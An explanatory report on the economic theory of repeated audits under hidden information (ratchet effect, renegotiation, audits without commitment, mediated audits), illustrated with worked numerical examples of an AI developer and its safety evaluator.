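# Repeated auditing under hidden information, and whether evaluation standards fall to the minimum

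## Audits, hidden information and renegotiation: the question and its terms

In an audit, an evaluator examines an auditee that knows more about itself than the evaluator does. Tax offices audit taxpayers, regulators audit the costs of electric utilities, and outside testers examine AI systems. Many audits are repeated, and what the evaluator learns in one changes what it demands in the next. The auditee can foresee this, so it has a reason to manage what the evaluator learns. Economists have built formal models of audits since 1979, mostly within contract theory and mechanism design (the study of which rules produce a desired outcome when people hold private information). Their papers usually call the evaluator the principal and the auditee the agent.

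A common worry is that repeated audits drift toward the minimum, with the evaluator eventually asking only for what the most reluctant auditee would have accepted anyway. Theory predicts this in some settings and the opposite in others.

### A developer and its evaluator

Suppose an AI developer knows whether its system is safe, but the evaluator does not. The evaluator tests the system, decides whether to approve it, and returns every six months to decide again. The developer's type is the fixed fact that only the developer knows, which here is whether the system is safe or unsafe. The evaluation standard is whatever the evaluator requires before approving the system, such as a pass mark, a degree of rigour or a rate of checking. The floor is the lowest standard that can hold in a given setting. A law may set the floor, or it may be the standard at which the most reluctant auditee would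 still agree to take part.

The evaluator begins with a prior, its belief before any test. Let the prior be 60 percent that the system is safe, and suppose that a safe system passes the test 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 30 percent of the time. Among 100 such developers, 54 have safe systems that pass and 12 have unsafe systems that pass. The chance that a system is safe, given a pass, is therefore

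0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82.

This revised belief is the posterior, and the formula is Bayes' rule. A fail would have lowered the belief to about 18 percent. Six months later, the posterior of 82 percent serves as the new prior, and a second pass on an independent run of the same test raises it to 93 percent. An evaluator that pays for its own tests may well decide then that a third is not worth the money.

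Real developers are seldom certain whether their systems are safe, but the models require only that one side know more than the other. It does matter which side knows what. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, studied a regulator and a firm over two periods. The firm knows its own efficiency and may try to look worse than it is. They contrast this with a model by the economist Bengt Holmström in which neither side knows the agent's ability, a competitive market sets the agent's pay, and the agent tries to look better than it is. The two models differ in several respects, so the contrast does not show which assumption reverses the behaviour.

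### What choices reveal

The evaluator learns from the auditee's choices as well as from test results. Suppose it offers the developer two tracks. On the full track, the developer spends 2 on preparation, takes the test described above, and receives a wide licence worth 10 if it passes. On the restricted track, it takes no test and receives a narrow licence worth 2. A developer with a safe system expects 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 from the full track, and one with an unsafe system expects 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. Since the restricted track gives either type 2, only the safe type prefers the full track, and the evaluator can infer the developer's type from its choice before seeing any test result.

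An offer like this is incentive compatible because each type does best by taking the option meant for it. Types separate when they choose different options, as they do here. If the narrow licence had been worth 8, both types would have pooled by taking it, and the evaluator's belief would have stayed at 60 percent.

If the evaluator knew the system was unsafe, it would grant no licence. Because it does not know, it can separate unsafe developers from safe ones only by leaving the unsafe developer a payoff of at least 1, which is what that developer could get by imitating a safe one. In this example it leaves 2. The unsafe developer's gain is called an information rent.

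The type that profits from imitating the other collects the rent. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator sees only a project's total cost, which equals the firm's inherent cost minus its effort. A firm with an inherent cost of 12 needs two units of effort to deliver the project at 10, while a firm with an inherent cost of 15 needs five. If the regulator pays enough to keep the weaker firm in business, the stronger firm can collect the same payment with three fewer units of effort, so the rent goes to the better type. An AI developer whose safety work costs little would be in the same position if it let its evaluator believe the work was expensive.

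An evaluator could devise many schemes more elaborate than two tracks, but a result called the revelation principle makes the search manageable. By this principle, whatever a scheme can achieve, the evaluator can also achieve by asking the auditee for its type under rules that make honesty the best answer. Given any scheme and the way each type would behave in it, the evaluator can instead have the auditee report a type, and then carry out whatever that type would have done. Lying then gives the auditee the same result as copying another type's behaviour in the original scheme, which it had already chosen not to do.

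The argument holds only if the principal honours the rules and the agent trusts that it will, as Gretschko and Wambach (2023) explain in *Stable Contracts under Renegotiation*. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, show what goes wrong when the principal can bind itself only for the current round. An honest report reveals the agent's type, and the principal is free to use that information in the next round.

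The two-track offer no longer separates the types when there is a second round. On its second visit the evaluator knows that everyone on the restricted track is unsafe, so it withdraws their licences. It also believes that everyone on the full track is safe, including any developer that failed the first test by bad luck, so it grants them all the wide licence without testing again. An unsafe developer therefore prefers the full track, where it expects 1 now and 10 later, to the restricted track, where it gets 2 in total.

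Doval and Skreta keep the honest report but limit what the principal sees of it. In their scheme, the agent reports its type to a device, which outputs a decision for the current round and a posterior belief that can be as vague as the design requires. They prove that schemes of this form can reproduce any equilibrium outcome available to a principal with only short-term commitment. The design therefore covers how much the evaluator learns as well as the standard. The next round's terms must also be the ones the evaluator will want by then, given what it has learned, a constraint that doesn't arise under full commitment. As Gretschko and Wambach point out, the approach presupposes a mediator that collects the agent's message in private, and an evaluator that reads the developer's files itself has no such mediator.

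### Changing the terms alone, and changing them by consent

Commitment is the ability to bind oneself to an action one will later prefer not to take. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator with full commitment would offer the same scheme in both periods, in effect promising not to use what it learns in the first. Evaluators can fall short of full commitment in two different ways.

In one case, the evaluator alone sets new terms each round, and the auditee can only accept them or quit. Laffont and Tirole analyse this case and give two reasons to expect it. A current administration cannot bind future ones, and somebody keeps discretion because contracts are costly to write and contingencies are hard to foresee. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) adds that long-term contracts are weakly enforced and verbal promises have limited force. In its model, the terms for the current period are binding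 once an agent accepts them, but promises about later periods are not. Every agent can see a broken promise and may punish it.

An evaluator with this power can raise or lower its standard. A developer that passes easily in January may face a harder or lighter test in July. The prospect of a harder test causes the ratchet effect, in which auditees hide what they can do because showing it raises later demands.

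The other failure is renegotiation, in which the agreed terms stay in force unless both sides prefer to replace them. In *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture*, Strulovici (2016) models this by letting the agent choose in every round between a new offer and the last contract it accepted. A developer with a signed agreement for a test of a given rigour will not accept a harder test unless a fee or a longer-lasting certificate compensates for it. If strictness is the only term being renegotiated, the auditee will accept only softer tests, so the standard can only fall.

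An evaluator may want to soften its terms once the prospect of an audit has induced the work it wanted. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, give the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the studying is over and everyone would gladly cancel the test, but pupils who foresee this do not study. An evaluator that schedules an expensive audit to induce six months of safety work faces the same temptation to cancel when the audit is due.

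Dewatripont and Maskin say agreed terms lose their appeal for two reasons, irreversible effort and new information. As an example of the second, a contract may include a wasteful term because it helps to sort the types, but once they are sorted, both sides would rather drop it. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that where contracts can cover every contingency, the option to renegotiate can only hurt the parties as judged at signing, since they could have written any useful change into the original. The option also changes what the parties let each other learn. Contracts that must survive renegotiation tend to reveal information more slowly, with some pooling early on, and the parties may choose to leave out a monitoring system because its findings would lead them to reopen the deal.

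Much of the theory depends on whether the evaluator can change the terms alone or needs the auditee's consent. If it can change them alone, the auditee protects itself by hiding its strengths. If it needs consent, the auditee doesn't face that threat, but the evaluator will be tempted to relax the strict standard that made the audit worth announcing. Economists were comparing the two cases by the end of the 1980s. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988) compared a sequence of short-term contracts with a long-term contract that the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. Laffont and Tirole (1990), in *Adverse selection and renegotiation in procurement*, asked whether renegotiated long-term contracts end up resembling short-term contracts or long-term contracts that are never renegotiated. Audit regimes can be of either kind. A regulator that rewrites its testing rules every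 year acts alone, but changing a testing agreement requires consent if either signatory can insist on the original terms.

The discussion so far has assumed that the auditee knows how firmly the evaluator can bind itself, but often it will not. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) studies a principal that alone knows how much it would lose by breaking a promise. A principal with a great deal to lose would like to benefit from its credibility, but one with little to lose can imitate it by making the same offer. In every equilibrium that survives the Intuitive Criterion, a standard restriction on what the agent may believe after an unexpected offer, all principals earn what the least committed principal would earn if the agent knew how committed it was, and they offer terms that the least committed principal might have offered. On this result, an evaluator gains nothing from its commitment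 power unless auditees can observe it. Payoffs fall to a minimum across evaluators at a single moment, but the result does not show whether standards decline from one visit to the next.

### Three claims about minimum standards

Talk of a pull toward minimum standards runs together at least three claims, which call for different evidence.

One possibility is that the evaluator's demands fall over the rounds. Gretschko and Wambach illustrate this with a seller who has no costs and a buyer whose valuation is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The seller asks 0.5. If every buyer with a valuation above 0.5 accepts, a buyer who refuses must value the good at less than 0.5, and both sides can then gain from a new offer at 0.25. But a buyer who values the good at 0.6 gains 0.1 by accepting at once and 0.35 by waiting, so that buyer refuses too, and the original plan fails. The same reasoning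 points to a further cut to 0.125, and a buyer who expects that cut may turn down 0.25 as well.

This is the logic of Coasian dynamics, with strictness in place of price. The auditor demands less over time because each refusal suggests that the auditee will not accept more. This logic depends on the auditee being free to refuse. If the law requires a developer to submit to a test, the auditor learns much less from its objections.

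A separate claim is that certificates come to show only that the holder met a minimum standard. This can be true even if the standard never changes, because the claim is about what a reader learns from the certificate. If the prior is again 60 percent, and safe systems pass the test 95 percent of the time and unsafe ones 90 percent, a pass raises the belief that a system is safe to only 61 percent. A demanding test can leave a similar gap in what readers know if the certificate records a pass without a score, since a system that barely passed and one that passed by a wide margin get the same certificate. The loss of information also doesn't have to be gradual. *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* models a firm and a worker who knows his own productivity. When the firm thinks the worker is unlikely to be productive, and both sides are very patient, the firm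 offers one contract to all types and never learns anything.

The remaining claim is that auditees do no more than the floor requires. Certificates without scores encourage this, because the evaluator gives no credit for extra safety work. The ratchet effect does too, because a developer that visibly exceeds the standard risks being held to a higher one. Liability, customers or the developer's own caution may still lead it to do more. Bare compliance is less worrying if the floor is high, since a field in which every developer just meets a strict standard may be safer than one in which a few far exceed a weak one.

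These claims can hold separately. Developers may do just enough to pass each time even if demands rise every year, and buyers may learn almost nothing from certificates even if the pass mark stays the same for a decade. Comparing successive versions of the test and its pass mark would show whether demands are falling. Comparing the later records of certified and uncertified systems would show whether certificates have stopped being informative. Bare compliance would appear as results bunched just above the pass mark, although auditees that prepare only for the test could produce the same pattern.

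Which of these claims holds depends on whether the evaluator can change the terms alone, whether the auditee can walk away, and how much each round reveals. It also depends on whether the two sides can find a renegotiation-proof scheme, one that never reaches a point where both would rather change its terms, and on how much less strict such a scheme has to be.

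## 1979 to 2017: audits planned in advance, and audits the auditor must still want to carry out

The commitment problem arises even when the evaluator and the auditee meet only once. Economists first set it aside by assuming that the evaluator carries out the audits it planned, whatever it has learned by then. Later they asked how much of the plan the evaluator would carry out if it audited only when it still wanted to.

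### Which reports to check

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts between two parties when only one sees how much it has earned. For example, a firm might borrow from an outside investor. Reporting its earnings costs the firm nothing, but proving them uses up resources, for instance to hire auditors. Before the project begins, the two sides agree which earnings must be verified and how much the firm will pay in each case.

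Without a check, the firm must pay the same amount whatever it earned. If it owed 120 after earning 300 but only 100 after earning 150, it would claim 150 either way. The firm will ask for a check only if that leaves it better off, so the payment after a check plus the cost of the check must be less than the fixed payment. Townsend shows that under the best contract meeting these conditions, the evaluator checks earnings only below a cut-off. An ordinary loan works this way, since the borrower either repays a fixed amount or declares bankruptcy and opens its books. An insurance policy with a deductible does too, since the insurer investigates only losses large enough to claim for. In both cases, the evaluator checks only auditees that ask for better terms.

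Under this contract, a report either always triggers a check or never does. Townsend also shows that random checks can do better, which he regards as a major criticism of the scheme. A liar weighs the penalty by the chance of a check, so if the penalty is heavy enough, checking a fraction of the reports deters lies just as well and saves the evaluator the cost of checking the rest.

In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) worked out the properties of efficient random audit schemes for a principal who wants a payment from an agent whose wealth it doesn't know. A wealthier agent pays more before any audit and faces a lower chance of one. The schemes also give a rebate to agents whom an audit shows to be honest. This widens the gap between what honest and dishonest agents can expect from an audit, so the principal can deter lies with fewer audits. Border and Sobel do not allow the principal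 to make a net payment to the agent, which limits the size of the rebates.

Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png extended Townsend's model in 1989 by letting the agent's effort affect his income. As Khalil summarises their results in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts* (1991), checks must be random, simple debt contracts are no longer optimal, and an agent who hands over more is less likely to be investigated.

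### A threat that works leaves nothing to find

Suppose that each auditee reports that it is "good" or "bad", and that the evaluator approves every "good" report unless an audit proves it false. A bad auditee gains 10 by lying successfully. If an audit exposes the lie, the auditee loses the 10 and pays a fine of 40. When the evaluator audits a fraction *a* of "good" reports, a lie is worth on average

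(1 − *a*) × 10 − *a* × 40 = 10 − 50*a*.

This falls to zero at *a* = 0.2, so an audit rate of 20 percent is just enough to deter lying. If an evaluator commits to this rate, nobody lies. When 40 of every 100 auditees are bad and an audit costs 3, the evaluator audits 12 of the 60 "good" reports and spends 36.

But once everyone has told the truth, the 12 audits cannot catch anyone, so the evaluator would rather skip them and save the 36. The auditees won't object, just as the pupils in Dewatripont and Maskin's example don't object when the teacher cancels Tuesday's test. Bad auditees who foresee this will lie. If all of them do, 40 percent of the "good" reports are false. Catching a lie is worth 30 to the evaluator, so an audit brings in 0.4 × 30 − 3 = 9 on average. The evaluator then wants to audit everybody, and bad auditees no longer gain by lying.

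The only stable outcome is one in which both sides are unpredictable. The evaluator will audit some "good" reports and skip others only if it is indifferent between the two, which requires 10 percent of those reports to be false, since 0.1 × 30 = 3. If a fraction *ℓ* of bad auditees lie, this means

40*ℓ* / (60 + 40*ℓ*) = 0.1, so *ℓ* = 1/6.

Out of 100 auditees, about 6.7 lie. The evaluator audits 20 percent of the 66.7 "good" reports, catches 1.3 liars and approves the other 5.3. If the value of a catch is the harm it prevents, the evaluator loses 200 without commitment (40 in audit costs and 160 in harm), against 36 with commitment. It audits "good" reports at the same rate in both cases, but without commitment it has a reason to audit only if some auditees lie.

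A larger fine does not reduce lying here. With a fine of 90, an audit rate of 10 percent would be enough to deter lying, but one sixth of bad auditees would still lie, because that fraction depends only on how much an audit costs the evaluator and how much the evaluator gains from catching a liar. Halving the cost of an audit to 1.5 would cut the fraction from 17 percent to about 8 percent.

Audits stop when bad auditees are rare. If fewer than 10 percent of auditees are bad, an audit isn't worth its cost even when all the bad ones lie, so they all lie. An evaluator that is 93 percent sure a system is safe, as after the two passes in the earlier example, would also stop auditing if it faced these costs and cared only about the current round. A good record can therefore reduce the audit rate to zero without any renegotiation.

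The same problem arises with Townsend's loans. In *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit*, the financier can't commit to audits, and the entrepreneur misreports the project's return with some probability.

Writing the audit rate into a contract may not solve the problem. Khalil points out that it is hard to tell whether an evaluator keeps to a random rate, and that even an evaluator who carries out every audit can save money by putting less effort into each. He accepts that a long relationship or a reputation at stake may make a promise to audit at a set rate credible, and he expects both to matter for a regulator. His example of auditing without such a promise is an employer who sometimes calls customers to check on a sales representative. The representative's contract typically doesn't mention how often the employer will call, and some guilty representatives go undetected.

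### Making the audit worth carrying out

Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, asked what contract an evaluator should offer if it knows it will face this temptation. In the model (an earlier version is in his dissertation), a principal hires an agent whose production cost is either low or high. A low-cost agent can claim high costs and collect a larger payment than it needs. The contract fixes the output and payment for each cost level but can't fix the chance of an audit.

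Suppose that a unit costs either 1 or 2 to make, an audit costs 0.5, and the fine for lying is 4. Under the contract, a high-cost agent makes *q* units and is paid 2*q*. A low-cost agent that pretends to be high-cost gains *q* if it isn't audited, so the principal must audit at a rate of *q*/(*q* + 4) to remove the expected gain from lying. When the principal catches a lie, it pays only the true cost and collects the fine, which leaves it better off by *q* + 4. It is therefore willing to audit once the share of high-cost claims that are false reaches 0.5/(*q* + 4). Raising *q* from 1 to 1.5 lowers that share from 10 percent to 9 percent and raises the audit rate from 20 percent to 27 percent.

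The principal therefore asks a high-cost agent for more output than it would want if it knew the agent's costs. The extra output is wasteful in itself, but it makes catching a liar more valuable, so auditing is worthwhile even when lying is less common. If the principal could commit to audits in advance, it would instead ask for too little output, because a smaller job leaves agents less to gain from pretending to have high costs.

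Khalil finds that when the principal (the evaluator) cannot commit to an audit policy, the agent earns no information rent at either cost level. The principal asks for more output and audits more often than it would with commitment, yet some agents still cheat. This is evidence against the idea that weak commitment always lowers standards, though the model has only two types and assumes that audits never make mistakes.

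The extra output also depends on the principal being able to withhold payment until after the audit. Khalil notes that if the principal must pay on delivery, the terms of the contract no longer affect how often agents lie, and the principal goes back to the outputs it would choose if it knew the agent's costs. If the fine is too small relative to the cost of an audit, the principal gives up auditing and pays low-cost agents a rent to be honest. In the example with 100 auditees, this would mean paying each of the 40 bad ones 10 to admit that they are bad, or 400 in total.

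Evaluators can also delegate the decision. *Delegation as Commitment* (1989) shows that a government auditing taxpayers can do as well as it would with full commitment if it delegates the audits to a manager whose pay follows a simple formula based on publicly observable totals. It cannot do as well by committing itself to the same totals while keeping control of the audits.

Delegating audits works only if the auditor stays independent. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) show in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* that an auditor can be useless if an auditee can compromise the auditor's independence fairly easily, and that even very stiff sanctions on fraud may not help.

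### Keeping the evaluator partly in the dark

Khalil's principal offers a menu of contracts and lets the agent choose. With full commitment, the revelation principle justifies a menu with one contract per type, from which every type chooses its own. Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz showed in 2001 how much of this still holds without commitment. Pollrich explains in *Mediated audits* (2017) that an evaluator that offers a menu still needs only as many contracts as there are types. Each type chooses the contract meant for it with positive probability, which may be less than one. In the example, "good" and "bad" are still enough messages, but one sixth of bad auditees send "good".

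That result applies to evaluators that use menus. Pollrich shows that an evaluator can often do better by putting a mediator between itself and the auditee. The auditee reports its type to the mediator in private, and the mediator then picks a contract at random, with odds that depend on the report. The evaluator sees the contract but not the report. (Later models also use contracts that send private signals to the auditee.)

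The argument in Pollrich's 2015 working paper also applies to the example with 100 auditees. The mediator labels every auditee that reports itself good as "good", and advises the evaluator to audit one in five of them. It labels an auditee that reports itself bad as "bad" 29 times out of 30. The other time, it labels the auditee "good" and advises an audit, and the auditee pays the fine.

When the mediator advises an audit, the evaluator knows that there are 12 good auditees for every 1.3 bad ones. Ten percent are bad, which is just enough to make the audit worthwhile. When the mediator advises against an audit, every auditee labelled "good" is good, so the evaluator has no reason to check. No bad auditee is approved in either case.

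A bad auditee that claims to be good still gets nothing on average, since it faces the same 20 percent audit rate as before. One that confesses has a 1 in 30 chance of being fined 40, so the evaluator must pay each auditee labelled "bad" about 1.38 to make confessing no worse than lying. If the fines go to someone other than the evaluator, the costs per 100 auditees are as follows.

| | With commitment | Without commitment | Without commitment, with a mediator |
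|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 12 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Bad auditees approved | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Cost of audits | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| Harm from bad auditees approved | 0 | 160 | 0 |
| Payments for confessing | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Total cost | 36 | 200 | 93 |

The scheme would fail if the evaluator could read the auditees' reports to the mediator, because it would then audit only those whose "good" labels were false. An auditee that told the mediator it was good would never face an audit, so every bad auditee would claim to be good. The evaluator has to know enough to find an audit worthwhile without being able to tell which of the auditees it faces are bad.

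The scheme fines auditees that have told the truth, which Pollrich acknowledges departs from the usual idea of punishing people for lying. The fine still deters lying because the chance of an audit is 1 in 5 after a false report but only 1 in 30 after a confession. The mediator must also stick to its odds, so the scheme still needs a credible promise, though not from the evaluator. Pollrich suggests that consultants with a mandate to negotiate the contract could act as the mediator, and the published version adds negotiated rulemaking, in which a regulator and the parties it regulates draw up rules together.

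A simpler remedy may be to make the payment depend on whether an audit takes place. Pollrich cites a result by Strausz that this removes the commitment problem if audits are perfect. For instance, the auditee could reimburse the evaluator for the cost of each audit, so the evaluator would save nothing by skipping one. Pollrich's own model excludes this by having the principal pay before deciding whether to audit.

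Even the best mediated scheme does not fully replace commitment. In one of Pollrich's numerical examples, an audit costs 0.01 and the two types are equally likely. Without commitment, the principal uses audits only if the penalty exceeds about 0.076, whereas a principal with full commitment would use them for any penalty above 0.01. With large penalties, the best scheme for two types uses three contracts, and no menu can reproduce it.

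### Many auditees and a public audit rate

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, return to an evaluator that can commit, but one facing a large population of auditees. If the auditees' behaviour could settle in more than one way, they assume the one worst for the evaluator. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a United States programme that pays monthly cash to applicants who claim to have less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency can check only a fraction of the claims.

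The evaluator announces an audit rate for each possible claim. A false claim is worth the payment it brings minus the audit rate times the penalty, whoever makes it. An honest claim is worth more to higher types because they are entitled to larger payments. The value of the best false claim is therefore a threshold. Auditees whose honest payment is below it lie, and those whose honest payment is above it tell the truth.

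Das and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types that are entitled to payments of 1 and 2. The penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4, so a lie is worth 2 − 4*p* at an audit rate of *p*, and low types do better by being honest once *p* exceeds one quarter. Just above that rate, everyone is honest and the evaluator's payoff is close to 1.875. At exactly one quarter, low types are indifferent between lying and honesty, and if they all lie, the evaluator's payoff is 0.25. This example has no best audit rate, because the evaluator could always improve on a rate above one quarter by choosing a slightly lower one that is still above it. If an evaluator lowered its audit rate slightly every year, behaviour would not change until the rate reached one quarter, when every low type might start lying at once.

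A fixed budget creates a further difficulty, because each false claim lowers the chance that any other claim is audited. Das and colleagues show that if the budget is at or below a certain level, there is always an equilibrium in which everybody claims to be the highest type, however the evaluator allocates its audits. In the example with 100 auditees, that level is 20 audits, even though 12 are enough if everyone is honest. Suppose the evaluator can carry out 15. If only the 60 good auditees report "good", it audits 25 percent of them, which is enough to deter lying, but if all 100 report "good", the rate drops to 15 percent, which is not enough. The same budget can therefore lead either to everyone reporting honestly or to everyone reporting "good", depending on what auditees expect one another to do.

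Das and colleagues also consider an evaluator that audits over many rounds without knowing the mix of types, which may change from one round to the next. They give a learning method whose average shortfall per round, compared with the best fixed audit plan in hindsight, shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. In their model, auditees respond only to the current round's audit rates, so none of them changes its behavior to influence what the evaluator will demand later.

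## 1985 to 1990: what repeated contracting does to demands

Between 1985 and 1990, economists worked out what happens when an auditee expects to face the same evaluator again and the evaluator cannot promise to ignore what it has learned. They found that the ratchet effect raises demands on auditees that show they can meet them, while Coasian dynamics lower demands on auditees that refuse.

### Paying an auditee to show what it can do

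Managers in centrally planned economies knew that if a factory produced more than expected, the planner would use that information to set harder terms, so they had a reason to hold output back. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983, published in a journal in 1985) models this for a planner that cannot commit to a rule for revising its terms.

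The amounts at stake add up quickly. Suppose an evaluator will visit an AI developer eleven times. On each visit it can give a lenient or a strict test, and it pays the developer just enough to cover what the test costs the type it believes it is facing. The lenient test costs a strong developer 3 less than it costs a weak one. A strong developer that passes for weak therefore keeps 3 on each visit, while one that has shown its strength keeps nothing. Let the discount factor be 0.9, meaning that a gain one visit from now is worth 0.9 of the same gain today. Hiding on the first visit is then worth

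3 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 17.6

over the ten later visits. To persuade a strong developer to reveal itself, the evaluator must leave it 17.6 better off on the first visit than if it hid.

An offer that generous also attracts weak developers. Suppose the strict test costs a strong developer 1 more than the lenient test, and a weak developer 8 more. The evaluator must pay 18.6 more for the strict test than for the lenient one. A weak developer can take the strict test once, gain 10.6, and quit when the evaluator returns with terms meant for strong developers. It loses nothing by quitting, because weak developers only break even on later visits. The two types separate only if the strict test costs weak developers at least 18.6 more than the lenient one.

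In the model by Freixas and colleagues, the planner pays a firm a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of output, and resets both after one period. A highly productive firm can hide its productivity by producing only as much as a less productive one would, but gives up some bonus income. Whether it hides depends on how this loss compares with the profit it can expect next period.

That profit is larger when fewer productive firms hide. If all of them hide, the planner learns nothing from low output. If hardly any do, low output is strong evidence of low productivity, so a firm that hides will get better terms. All productive firms therefore hide if the loss from hiding is small enough, and all reveal themselves if it is large enough. In between, Freixas and colleagues find that productive firms randomise between the two, so the planner learns the type of some firms but not of others.

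A larger bonus usually makes it more expensive for a firm to hide its productivity, because the firm loses more for each unit of output it holds back. Freixas and colleagues calculate how large the bonus must be for full separation in an example where costs rise with the square of output. The benchmark is the bonus the planner would set if it knew the firm's productivity. With a discount factor of 0.9, their formula gives 1.34 times the benchmark if the productive firm is twice as productive as the other, and 3.15 times if it is only 10 percent more productive. Separating the types is most expensive when they are nearly alike, which is also when it is least useful.

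Freixas and colleagues show that the planner may respond by making its first offer demanding enough that only productive firms will accept it, even if it would have wanted both kinds of firm to operate in a one-period relationship. A productive firm can then hide its productivity only by shutting down, a much larger sacrifice than producing a little less. The audit equivalent would be an opening standard so high that weak auditees go without approval.

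A planner that could commit would never do worse than one that could not, since it could announce in advance whatever it would have done anyway. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners seldom commit. One is that a planner expects to learn about the firm from sources other than the firm's output, and a binding plan would have to specify a response to everything the planner might learn.

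They also give examples from outside central planning, such as an efficient typist who is given more typing and a regulated firm whose permitted price falls after it cuts its costs. The example closest to safety testing is a 1982 study by Yao of how car makers behave when they expect the government to revise its emissions rules. Laffont and Tirole add an anecdote about garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories so as not to look too productive.

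### Why fine grading breaks down

A sufficiently selective test can separate strong from weak when there are only two types, but Laffont and Tirole consider a regulator facing a firm whose inherent cost could lie anywhere within a range. They prove that no first-period scheme separates all the types, even if full separation would be the best single-period policy.

If the scheme separated every type, a firm with an inherent cost of 12 could gain by imitating one with an inherent cost of 12.1. The regulator would believe the imitation and, in the second period, pay for about 0.1 more effort than the firm needs to exert. The firm would lose much less than that in the first period, because it was already choosing its best option, and a small step away from that option reduces its payoff very little.

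The regulator could try to offset this temptation by raising the first-period reward for revealing a cost of 12 enough to cover both the extra effort and the lost second-period gain. But the firm at 12.1 has almost the same costs, so it could claim to be the firm at 12, collect nearly the same reward and then quit. The regulator therefore cannot make it worthwhile for both firms to reveal their true costs.

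This argument depends on the firm's option to quit. In classic signalling models, when a type is mistaken for a slightly higher or slightly lower one, the gain from one mistake equals the loss from the other. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm that the regulator mistakes for a better one avoids the loss by leaving. They cite work by David Baron and David Besanko in which separation is possible in the first period because the firm is committed to stay and the regulator must treat it fairly. A legal duty to undergo audits might therefore allow finer grading, but only if the law also limits what the evaluator can demand of those it has graded highly.

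A regulator without such a law can still sort firms into bands, provided the bands are far apart. Laffont and Tirole show that if the burden of effort rises with the square of effort, the cost targets of any two bands must differ by at least the discount factor times the efficient level of effort. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap must be at least 90 percent of the efficient level. By the same logic, an evaluator might be able to sustain two or three widely spaced grades but not a hundred-point scale.

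If the regulator is only slightly unsure about the firm's cost, even bands stop being worthwhile. Laffont and Tirole show that only a very intricate scheme might improve on a single target for everyone, and even then some widely different types would choose the same target. They could not prove that the single target is always best, but in their working version they argue that it has a practical advantage, because the intricate schemes require very precise knowledge of the situation.

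A single target doesn't have to be a low one. When all costs in the range are equally likely, average first-period effort under the best single target is the same as it would be with full commitment. The most efficient firms coast. The regulator expects this and sets the target high, so the least efficient firms work harder than they would if it knew their type. The ratchet effect can therefore lead every firm to do exactly what the target requires, and teach the regulator nothing, without lowering the standard.

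### How refusals bring a demand down

The argument that repeated contracting lowers demands comes from the economics of durable goods. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling something durable competes with its own later offers. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (Li, 2026) summarises the standard result that a seller who cannot commit to future prices loses bargaining power as its offers become more frequent. Li traces the canonical formal results to papers by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Jean Tirole in 1985 and by Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson in 1986.

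These economists wrote about prices. This report treats the price as an evaluation standard to show how their argument would apply to an audit. Suppose each developer needs one permanent approval. A strong developer would accept any standard up to 10, a weak one any standard up to 4, and 60 percent of developers are strong. A developer gains the difference between the highest standard it would accept and the one it has to meet. The evaluator's gain from each approval equals the standard the developer has to meet.

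If the evaluator can make only one demand and is bound by it, it asks for 10. Only strong developers accept, so the evaluator's average gain is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Everyone would accept a demand of 4, but the evaluator would then gain only 4.

Now let the evaluator come back after a refusal. Once it believes that only weak developers are left, it will ask for 4, and a strong developer that has waited for this offer gains 6. If the offer is *n* rounds away and the discount factor is δ, waiting is worth 6δⁿ today. A strong developer will therefore accept a standard of at most

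10 − 6δⁿ.

At δ = 0.99, this is 4.06 one round before the last offer and 4.29 five rounds before it.

How high the evaluator can start depends on how long it is willing to hold out. It could ask for 4.06 now, which only strong developers accept, and ask the rest for 4 in the next round. Or it could ask everyone for 4 immediately. If a fraction *q* of the remaining developers are strong, waiting is worthwhile when

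*q* × 4.06 + (1 − *q*) × 0.99 × 4 > 4,

which means *q* must exceed 0.4. With 60 percent strong, the evaluator therefore prefers to ask for 4.06 first.

The evaluator could also try starting one round earlier, at 4.12. But if every strong developer accepted 4.12, the evaluator would know that the rest were weak and would drop straight to 4, so a strong developer would do better to refuse. The evaluator would go on to ask for 4.06 only if at least 40 percent of the developers that refused were strong. Out of 100 developers, about 33 strong ones could accept 4.12 and 27 could accept 4.06 a round later, leaving the 40 weak ones to accept 4 the round after. The evaluator's total would be 401.3, slightly less than the 402 it gets by starting at 4.06.

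So the evaluator starts by demanding 4.06, although it would have insisted on 10 if it could have committed to that demand in advance. When 60 percent of types are strong, it makes exactly one demand above 4. The discount factor affects the size of that demand but not the number of demands above 4.

| Discount factor | First demand | Second demand | Evaluator's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
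| 0.9 | 4.6 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.06 | 4 | 4.02 |
| Single binding demand | 10 | None | 6 |

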